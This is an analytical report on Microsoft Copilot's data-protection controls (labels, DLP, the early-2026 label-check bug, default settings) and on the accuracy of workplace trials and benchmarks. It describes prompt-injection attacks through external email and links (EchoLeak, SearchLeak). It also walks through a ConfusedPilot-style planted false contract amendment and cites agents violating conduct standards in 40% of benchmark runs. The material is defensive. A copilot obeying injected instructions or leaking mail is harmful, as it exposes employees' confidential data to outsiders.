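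A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" applies to a single file or email and stays with it, and other software can apply rules to the labelled item. Collab365's *Sensitivity label setting expands Copilot content blocking* describes one such rule, a setting in the label itself that stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a labelled file to Microsoft's online services for content analysis. Microsoft scheduled the setting's general release for June 2026.

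Labelling files correctly is difficult. People forget to apply labels or choose the wrong one, and documents from before the organisation introduced labels have none. A document library can give new files a default label, but the default doesn't apply to older files that nobody has changed since it was set.

Microsoft has recently added a way to label these older files. Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, considers it a good idea with one weakness. Each organisation can have only one such policy, and it can cover only ten sites, so a company with hundreds of sites would have to choose carefully which ones to include.

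Microsoft also has a more general system that labels files automatically. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) gives its limit as 500,000 files per organisation per day. (Purview is Microsoft's set of data protection tools.) At that rate, a company with 20 million unlabelled files would need at least 40 days, which is manageable. Choosing the right label is harder. An automatic rule may recognise bank account numbers, but a memo about closing a factory may contain nothing such a rule would detect.

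#### DLP rules

An administrator can write a data loss prevention rule that names one or more labels, and Copilot then leaves the contents of files and emails with those labels out of its answers. The rule applies even when the employee has permission to read the item.

Copilot can still reveal that a blocked item exists. Microsoft states that such items may appear among an answer's sources. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. That reply revealed little, but if a file called "Leeds office closure" were listed as a source, its title would disclose the confidential information.

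Telling users that content was omitted at least keeps them from mistaking a partial summary for a complete one. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, shows Copilot's notice that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. Administrators can now add a link to their own explanation. The notice makes the answer more reliable, but slightly weakens secrecy by revealing that restricted content exists. This seems worthwhile for most documents, and an organisation can give the rest neutral file names.

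Data loss prevention (DLP) rules have expanded in stages. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) explained that the first version didn't stop Copilot from using a sensitive document an employee had open in Word. A month later, Microsoft announced that it would extend the rules to the Office applications. They still covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive until Microsoft (2026) extended them to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere.

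According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, the rules did not cover emails sent before 1 January 2025 or calendar invitations. They would therefore not protect a labelled email from 2023 that contains salaries. DLP also doesn't scan the contents of files that employees upload into a prompt.

Unlabelled files are the largest gap. DLP can also look for sensitive data itself, such as a credit card or passport number, but for Copilot it has checked only the text an employee types. A rule can block a prompt in which the clerk types a card number, but it doesn't detect the same number in an unlabelled spreadsheet. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* makes the same point about organisations that haven't classified their data well.

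The table shows what happens when the clerk asks about pay and the company has applied only the control in that row.

| Control | What Copilot does with the salary spreadsheet | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers from it | The whole file |
| Corrected access rights | Can't find it for the clerk | Copies in other places |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Leaves it out of its search | The file itself, to anyone with the link |
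| DLP rule for labelled files | Doesn't use the contents | The file's name, the file itself if opened directly, and any unlabelled copies |

Only the last two controls also limit what Copilot can do for the HR manager, who has a right to the file. An organisation therefore has reason to use them as well as correcting permissions, starting with the few sites that hold its most sensitive data.

### The failure of the label check in early 2026

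On 3 February 2026, Microsoft warned customers that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that labels and DLP rules should have kept from it. Microsoft tracked the bug as CW1226324. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The inbox seems to have been unaffected, but a sent reply often includes the messages it answers, so Copilot may have read some incoming mail too.

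The bug lasted about four weeks, although its exact start is uncertain. Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, customers first reported it that day. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* notes that the date could instead be when an update broke the check, in which case customers reported it later.

According to a log of Microsoft's alerts from 3 February, seen by The Stack, Microsoft identified the faulty code and began sending out a correction within three hours of first recording the problem. But 13 days had already passed since 21 January, and the correction was still reaching some customers on 19 February. Noticing the problem and distributing the correction took most of the time.

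ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because users had written the emails themselves and could not use the bug to read a colleague's drafts.

But the statement doesn't address why organisations use these rules. Employees can already read their own confidential mail. A DLP rule for Copilot is meant to keep that mail away from the AI system, for instance so that a hidden instruction in another email can't make Copilot find it and send it out. While the bug lasted, two folders lacked this protection. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about whether Copilot had sent any data outside customers' organisations.

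Microsoft also maintained that its data protection policies had "remained intact". The customers' settings may have been unchanged, but Copilot wasn't following them. An administrator who checked them would have seen a correct rule and had no reason to suspect a problem.

The case shows that a label protects an email only if the program that reads the email checks the label every time. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires this. A rule that covers the inbox but misses Sent Items fails badly, because a copy of every confidential email an employee sends normally ends up there. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros observes that this folder should have been easy to test before release.

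In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Banerjee (2026) asked how vulnerable the company's data protection was after the bug. The volunteer moderator Vasil Michev replied, in the accepted answer, that nothing can protect data from changes in code, whether intentional or not. This is true of access rights too, because software also enforces those, but it doesn't make all controls equally fragile. In this case the label check failed while, by Microsoft's account, the access check kept working, so the damage was smaller than if one piece of code had done both jobs.

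Customers can also test the rules themselves. The Project Bunny test takes only a few minutes and needs no access to Microsoft's code. An administrator could put labelled messages with invented project names in several folders and ask Copilot about each of them every week. This would probably have exposed this bug within days of its appearing, and it would also catch a customer's own mistakes, such as a rule that names the wrong label.

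### Default settings

CISA's principle that vendors should take responsibility for their customers' security matters most for default settings, because these determine what happens to a customer who never looks at them. Most of Microsoft's controls for Copilot require the customer to act first.

#### External email

EchoLeak and ReLeak both began with an email from outside the organisation. In 2026 Microsoft developed a control that stops Copilot from referring to, summarising or basing answers on external email (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot still uses internal mail and documents, and employees still receive and read their external mail. The control is off by default, so an administrator has to enable it.

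Microsoft's *What's new* lists an email condition for data loss prevention (DLP) among its June 2026 previews. Asböck (2026) confirmed in August, in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, that customers could use the control. Microsoft first planned general release for July and August 2026, then moved it to January and February 2027. If Microsoft keeps to that schedule, the control will reach general release about 20 months after Aim Security published EchoLeak.

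The control would probably have stopped both attacks, because Copilot wouldn't have used the attacker's email, but nobody seems to have published a test. According to Asböck, it compares the domain in the sender's address with the organisation's own domains and doesn't inspect the content. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account would therefore get past it, and an outside message that a colleague forwards presumably would too. The control also wouldn't help with SearchLeak, where the attacker's instruction came from a link.

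There is a reasonable case for leaving the control off, because with it on, a sales team would lose much of what it bought the product for. If Copilot suddenly stopped using half the mailbox, a customer might also think it was broken, although Copilot notifies users that it has restricted the information.

A secure-by-design product would start with the control on and let administrators switch it off for teams that need external email. Administrators can already choose which employees a policy covers. The present default makes Copilot more useful on the first day, but it exposes customers who haven't heard of the setting to a risk they didn't choose. Isolating external email would be better, but until a vendor can show that its isolation works, excluding external email is the safer default for employees who handle very sensitive data and rarely need help with outside mail.

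#### Unlabelled content in Cowork

The assistant Microsoft Cowork carries out tasks for employees, so an exposed file could have wider consequences than a wrong answer in a chat. Microsoft (2026) scheduled data loss prevention (DLP) for Cowork for general release in October 2026. DLP keeps labelled material out of Cowork's sources and blocks prompts containing sensitive data. Hoitingh reports that Cowork inherits an organisation's existing Copilot rules. This is a good default because the organisation doesn't have to remember to write them again for a new product.

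The rules for files still depend on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to add a control in January 2027 that would exclude files and emails from Cowork if Microsoft's software has already found sensitive data in them, even if nobody has labelled them. This would exclude the salary spreadsheet if the software had scanned it and recognised its contents.

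That condition matters for old files. Microsoft also plans a January preview of a feature that automatically reclassifies data when its detection improves, including files that nobody has touched in years. The two features would complement each other, but Hoitingh advises treating Microsoft's dates as planning signals rather than commitments. The six-month delay to the external email control supports his advice.

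In *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, Hoitingh (2026) reported in December that most of the features Microsoft announced at its November conference would enter preview in January. One would scan files that employees upload or link to in a prompt. Until then, Copilot's data loss prevention (DLP) rules would not check the contents of those files.

The table summarises what a customer had to do at the end of 2026 to get each kind of protection.

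| Protection | What the customer has to do | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep labelled files and emails out of Copilot's answers | Label the items and create a rule | General release in June 2025 |
| Keep sensitive data in prompts out of web searches | Create or update a rule | Rollout planned from March 2026 |
| Keep external email out of Copilot's sources | Create a rule | Preview, with general release planned for early 2027 |
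| Keep unlabelled sensitive content out of Cowork | Wait for the release | Planned for January 2027 |

Microsoft confirms that administrators must also opt in to the web search protection. A large company with a security team can manage all this, but a firm of 50 people may have only one administrator, who also has other IT duties, even though its salary file is just as private.

### How much data organisations expose

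None of this shows how much private data copilots expose, or how far the controls reduce that exposure. The most useful evidence would be a measurement of what employees could retrieve before and after an organisation corrected its permissions, but no organisation seems to have published one.

Microsoft would be well placed to do so. It describes its own default labels, automatic labelling and removal of old records, but gives no figures for their effect. Microsoft (2026) also advertised a conference session on how it had managed access to its own data and reduced oversharing before deploying Copilot widely. This shows that Microsoft considered the work necessary, but not how much the work achieved.

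Surveys are the main alternative, but they are weak evidence. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot over concerns AI could expose confidential* reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it could expose SharePoint data, and that 73% were concerned that AI was already bringing up sensitive information internally. IDM cites a survey of IT leaders by the research company Gartner, which found that oversharing had led 40% of organisations to delay Copilot by three months or more.

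The two surveys covered different questions, so their figures don't contradict each other. Both measure what managers feared and did, but neither counts exposed files. CoreView sells software for fixing SharePoint permissions, so alarming results help its business.

CoreView found that 54% of the organisations that rated their Microsoft 365 security as "established" or "advanced" lacked at least one basic control, such as extra sign-in checks for administrators. Managers' impressions of what Copilot exposes may be no more accurate than these ratings, which is a reason to doubt CoreView's other findings.

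CoreView's survey helps explain why permissions stay too wide. It found that 63% of organisations postpone or limit reviews of user access because they take too long, and 46% struggle to get employees to complete them. These answers are probably more dependable than the respondents' estimates of risk, because respondents know whether they have held a review. The answers also suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on one large clean-up, because new sharing mistakes will accumulate without later reviews.

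An organisation could measure its own exposure with a fairly small test. Twenty employees from different departments would each ask the copilot the same 50 questions about matters such as pay, redundancies and medical leave. The owners of the data would then count how many of the 1,000 answers revealed something the employee shouldn't have seen. If the count fell from 80 to 20 after the clean-up, exposure on those questions would have fallen by 75%.

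The organisation would also need to ask the copilot ordinary work questions before and after, to measure utility as the attack tests do. The results would apply only to those questions, but the organisation would still learn more from them than from another survey of managers' concerns.

### Legal duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require manufacturers of many products with digital elements, including software, to supply them with a secure default configuration. The duty applies to products sold in the EU from 11 December 2027, where a secure default is applicable in light of an assessment of the product's risks. The Act also covers online processing that the manufacturer provides and that the product needs to perform one of its functions, so it probably covers a copilot built into an installed copy of Word. It may not cover a copilot that people use only through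 a website, because it mostly leaves standalone online services to other laws.

The Act doesn't specify whether a copilot that reads email from outsiders by default is secure. Regulators and technical standards will have to settle that, and a vendor could argue that reading email is the product's purpose.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer that decides how to use personal data must ensure that, by default, it processes only the data necessary for each purpose and limits who can access it. A salary folder open to 2,000 people is hard to reconcile with that rule, whether or not the company has a copilot. The vendor, which usually processes the data on the employer's behalf, must keep the processing secure, but it can't know which six employees are supposed to see the salaries.

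## Whether a secure copilot also gives correct results

A copilot that keeps every file private can still give wrong answers. Suppose an office manager asks for the deadline for giving notice to end the company's cleaning contract. The original contract set the deadline at 30 September, but a later amendment moved it to 30 June. The copilot finds only the original and answers 30 September. The company misses the deadline and has to pay for another year of cleaning, even though no data left the company and the manager was entitled to see everything the copilot used.

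### How each practice affects the answer

Least privilege can improve or reduce the accuracy of a copilot's answers. If the company removes outdated documents from the copilot's search, the copilot has fewer wrong dates to find. But if the amendment is in a legal folder that the manager can't open, the copilot can't use it either. A DLP rule could also keep the amendment out of the answer, though Copilot's notice about omitted content would give the manager a reason to ask the legal team.

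Missing sources can make a copilot much less accurate. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about workplace records that conflict with each other and change over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 52.6% of the questions correctly when the search returned 10 records, and 68.0% when it returned 50. The test varied the number of records, not who could read them, so it doesn't measure the effect of tighter permissions. But the results suggest that a company should remove documents because they are out of date, not just to give the copilot less to read.

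Isolation protects the copilot's choice of action but does not ensure that the content is true. A quarantined model that read the original contract could return 30 September, and the system would accept it because it is a valid date. Most of the designs would likewise pass on a falsified invoice total.

Human confirmation helps only if the reviewer can check the answer. If the copilot asks the manager to approve a calendar reminder for 30 September, she has nothing to compare the date with. A link to the relevant clause would usually help, but here it would lead to the original contract and seem to confirm the wrong date. To catch the error, she would have to think to look for an amendment, and reviewers tend to pay less attention after many routine approvals.

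Undo limits the harm from an error that somebody notices in time. The manager can easily correct the reminder in May. After 30 June, she can still correct it, but the company has lost its right to cancel.

### What workplace trials measured

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a three-month trial with 1,000 licences in late 2024. Of the 300 participants who completed diaries, 72% were satisfied with Copilot. When asked whether they had come across false or misleading information presented as fact, 22% said yes and 43% said no, while the rest were unsure, hadn't used it or didn't answer. The 22% includes only people who noticed an error, and others may have received one without realising.

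The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst who didn't know which people had used Copilot marked the accuracy of each result from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
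| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |

In the observed tasks, Copilot users wrote better summaries in less than a third of the time, but their data analysis was slower and less accurate. In the diaries, participants had reported saving an average of 0.6 hours per data analysis task, even after the evaluators adjusted for unused results and unnecessary work. People may have overestimated how much Copilot helped them with data. But each group in the observed tasks had at most three people, so one person who was bad at Excel could have changed the result considerably.

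*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in a larger experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. The researchers measured each person's ability, then gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI tool built on GPT-4o. The graders didn't know who had used it.

On questions about insurance companies' reports, people with the tool scored 17% higher than people without it and reported finishing in 33 minutes instead of 50. On data analysis, they scored lower, with 32.3 out of 40 compared with 36.5. The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of a report. People who used it did worse on questions that required information from throughout the document, a problem similar to finding a contract's amendment. Newer models may have narrowed both gaps.

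The Australian government's trial relied mainly on participants' own assessments. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Approach and methodology*, over 2,000 participants from more than 50 agencies contributed through surveys, interviews and focus groups. The agency's *Evaluation findings* report that inaccuracy reduced the productivity benefits because staff had to check and edit the results. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their activities. 61% of managers couldn't confidently recognise Copilot's work, so they might not know which documents needed a closer look.

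iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reports that some staff found checking and editing a summary took longer than writing it themselves. IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings* reports that many staff carefully checked the results for errors, and that focus group participants wouldn't use Copilot for important documents.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. It estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as job role and enthusiasm for AI. Users also judged its accuracy, and 85% rated its meeting notes as good or very good. Their confidence often came from already knowing the material, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

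Self-reported time savings are less dependable. In an earlier laboratory study by Microsoft (2024), 147 freelancers did four office tasks. Those with Copilot said it had saved them 36 minutes, but they finished only 12 minutes faster than the group without it. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The 19-minute estimate also relies on self-reports, so it could be too high, although the comparison group makes it more credible than users' estimates alone.

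The other 2026 evaluation measured quality directly. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for staff in Colorado who decide unemployment claims. It suggested follow-up questions for the worker or employer. Eight adjudicators worked on old cases, alternating between weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared drafts for the same case without knowing how each was written.

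All eight adjudicators considered the tool useful. But compared with a control group, reviewers found no significant improvement in quality, and the average time fell by only four seconds, which was also not significant. The tool wrote a first draft quickly, but on complex cases the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing it. In a small set of comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts 54% of the time and the questions staff had originally sent 31% of the time.

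The adjudicators knew they were in a trial and had no backlog to clear, so they may have worked more carefully than usual. The tool might help more in a busy office or with inexperienced staff. The trial measured the quality of the questions, not whether the final decisions were correct.

For security, Colorado's claims data had to stay inside the state's own computing environment, so Magesh and colleagues used LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model that could run there. This was a sensible way to protect the records, but it ruled out the more capable models that companies offer only through their own servers. The trial can't show whether one of those would have done better.

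### Answers drawn from company documents

Benchmarks can measure errors more precisely than most workplace trials because the correct answers are known in advance. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether a model can find and combine information from a large collection of documents.

| Test | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), March | Answer questions using a large collection of documents | Under 50% for agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
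| *AGORA* (2026), June | Find or calculate a single number from workplace archives | 59.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *MMEnterprise-Bench*, October | Answer questions from text and images in workplace records | 68.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Looking up documents improves accuracy. In *OfficeQA Pro*, models that relied only on their training answered less than 5% of questions correctly, while agents with access to the documents averaged 34.1%. But even in the best result in the table, almost one answer in three was wrong.

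Smaller models did far worse. In *AGORA*, Qwen3.5-9B scored 3% or less in five of the eight subject areas. An organisation that runs a small model on its own servers to protect its data could therefore end up with a copilot that is almost useless for this kind of work.

These error rates don't apply to everyday requests, because researchers choose difficult questions to tell the models apart. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably do better. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of question. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), nine models answered 33 questions about a simulated company, three times each. Their average accuracy was 39.6% on questions that spanned several systems, but only 3.7% on multi-hop questions, where later steps depend on earlier answers. These averages are rough because there were so few questions.

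A copilot's measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used 615 questions about business cases. With partial credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6%. The scores were much lower when an answer had to meet every requirement. Partial credit is reasonable for a first draft that somebody will complete, but a contract summary with nine correct facts and the wrong deadline could be worse than no summary.

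Most of these tests measure only correctness. The CI-Work test, listed in the survey *Work Agents* (2026), is closer to what an organisation needs because it scores both whether an agent passes on essential information and whether it leaks sensitive information.

### Success over several steps

Longer tasks give a copilot more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and errors are independent, the probability of completing ten steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

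| Success rate of each step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A check after each step can improve these figures. If it caught and corrected half the errors, the success rate for each step would rise from 98% to 99%, and the rate over ten steps would rise from 82% to 90%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors rarely are. A copilot may correct an earlier mistake, or it may misread the contract at the start and get every later step wrong.

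Repeating whole tasks avoids the need to assume independence. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) ran Agent S3, an agent using GPT-5, ten times on each task in a set of computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on about 42% it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A buyer who saw it succeed once at one of these tasks could not tell that it sometimes fails.

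The paper attributes the variation partly to ambiguous instructions, which an organisation can reduce. If the manager had asked for the notice deadline "including any amendments", the copilot might have searched for the missing document. Randomness in the model's output and changes in its approach between runs are harder for an organisation to control.

Newer models are also inconsistent. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave models five attempts at each software engineering task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks at least once on 36 tasks, but all five times on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned them at least once on 47 tasks and all five times on 9. Opus 5.5 would suit someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, while Astra would suit someone who needs the first attempt to be right. The figures themselves don't carry over to office work, since the tasks were all programming.

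An agent can also finish its task but behave badly along the way. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found violations of its standards of conduct in 918 of 2,304 runs (40%). The four best models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, had rates of 22% to 24%. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5, so an organisation can't assume an update will make its copilot more dependable.

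### Documents planted to mislead

An attacker can cause wrong answers deliberately. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) was an early demonstration of this risk on Copilot for Microsoft 365. In its scenario, the attacker is an employee who wants to change the answer Copilot gives a colleague. Colleagues trust Copilot, so they may accept a claim they would have questioned if it had come directly from the attacker.

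Suppose an employee wants the company to keep its cleaning firm. He saves a false amendment in a shared folder, with a notice deadline of 31 December. If the copilot finds it, the manager gets the wrong date. The copilot hasn't sent any data out or taken any action, so a check on tool calls would have nothing to block. A rule against external email wouldn't apply because the document came from inside the company. The document doesn't need to contain a hidden instruction, so an injection classifier might find nothing suspicious.

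*ConfusedPilot* notes that Copilot can link to the documents behind an answer. These links would help the manager find out who wrote the amendment, but only if she already had doubts. If she only checked the answer against the document, the false amendment would confirm the answer.

Researchers have since tried to limit the effect of false information, with partial success. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent takes the median of many scores, which works for opinions but not for a contract, where one genuine amendment should override any number of older copies. The filter that Zhang and colleagues tested worked less well against misstated facts than against direct instructions, even though the user had told the agent which record to trust, which an office manager might not think to do.

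A company could make that choice for her by keeping signed contracts in a folder that only the legal team can edit, and setting up the copilot to take contract dates only from there. This applies least privilege to writing as well as reading. The employee could still save his false amendment elsewhere, but the copilot wouldn't use it for the deadline. The method depends on the legal team filing every amendment, and it's practical only for facts that have an obvious official source.

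### Limiting the damage or checking every answer

Supporters of secure design can reasonably argue that a copilot doesn't need to be right every time. If it can only prepare drafts, open a few files and make reversible changes, most of its mistakes will do little harm. Organisations already manage new employees in much the same way.

The opposing argument is that somebody still has to find the mistakes, and that this work can cancel the benefit. Both arguments can be correct, depending on the task. A rough calculation shows why:

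Net benefit = time saved − time spent checking − (probability of a missed error × cost of that error)

Suppose a copilot saves 30 minutes per request, checking its answer takes 10 minutes, and 2% of answers are still wrong after checking. If a missed error in meeting notes takes an hour to fix, errors take up an average of 1.2 minutes per request, and the net saving is almost 19 minutes. If a missed contract deadline costs the equivalent of 100 hours' work, the average loss from errors is 120 minutes per request, and using the copilot results in a net loss of 100 minutes.

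Secure design mainly limits the damage an error does. It works well when the copilot itself would cause the damage, for example by deleting a file or sending a message. It does much less when an employee relies on a wrong answer, because the damage then happens outside the system, where no permission rule would stop the manager from writing 30 September in her diary.

Limits on damage are therefore most useful for drafts, file organisation and summaries of meetings that the user attended, where errors are usually easy to notice and reverse. In the Department for Business and Trade's results, Copilot users finished summaries about 29 minutes sooner, so they could have spent another 20 minutes checking and still saved time. If the department's results hold more widely, data analysis in Excel doesn't leave time for this, because Copilot users were slower even before any extra checking.

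Time spent checking is most likely to cancel the benefit of a copilot in legal work, complex spreadsheets and questions that require many documents. A manager may have to repeat the whole search to verify that a contract has no later amendment. Staff in legal and policy roles told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot was less useful to them, and one explained that every word of a legal text has to be right.

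Leaving out these costs can make the financial case look better than it is. Australia's Treasury estimated that a licence for a mid-level employee could pay for itself by freeing 13 minutes a week for more valuable work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. A copilot used for routine drafting could well meet that low threshold. But one missed contract deadline could cost more than the licence saves in a year.

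Some high-stakes tasks are quick to check. A program can compare an invoice total with the purchase order in a fraction of a second, regardless of how the copilot obtained the figure. An organisation can therefore use a fairly unreliable copilot for such tasks if it has a trusted record to check against and the program blocks any result that doesn't match.
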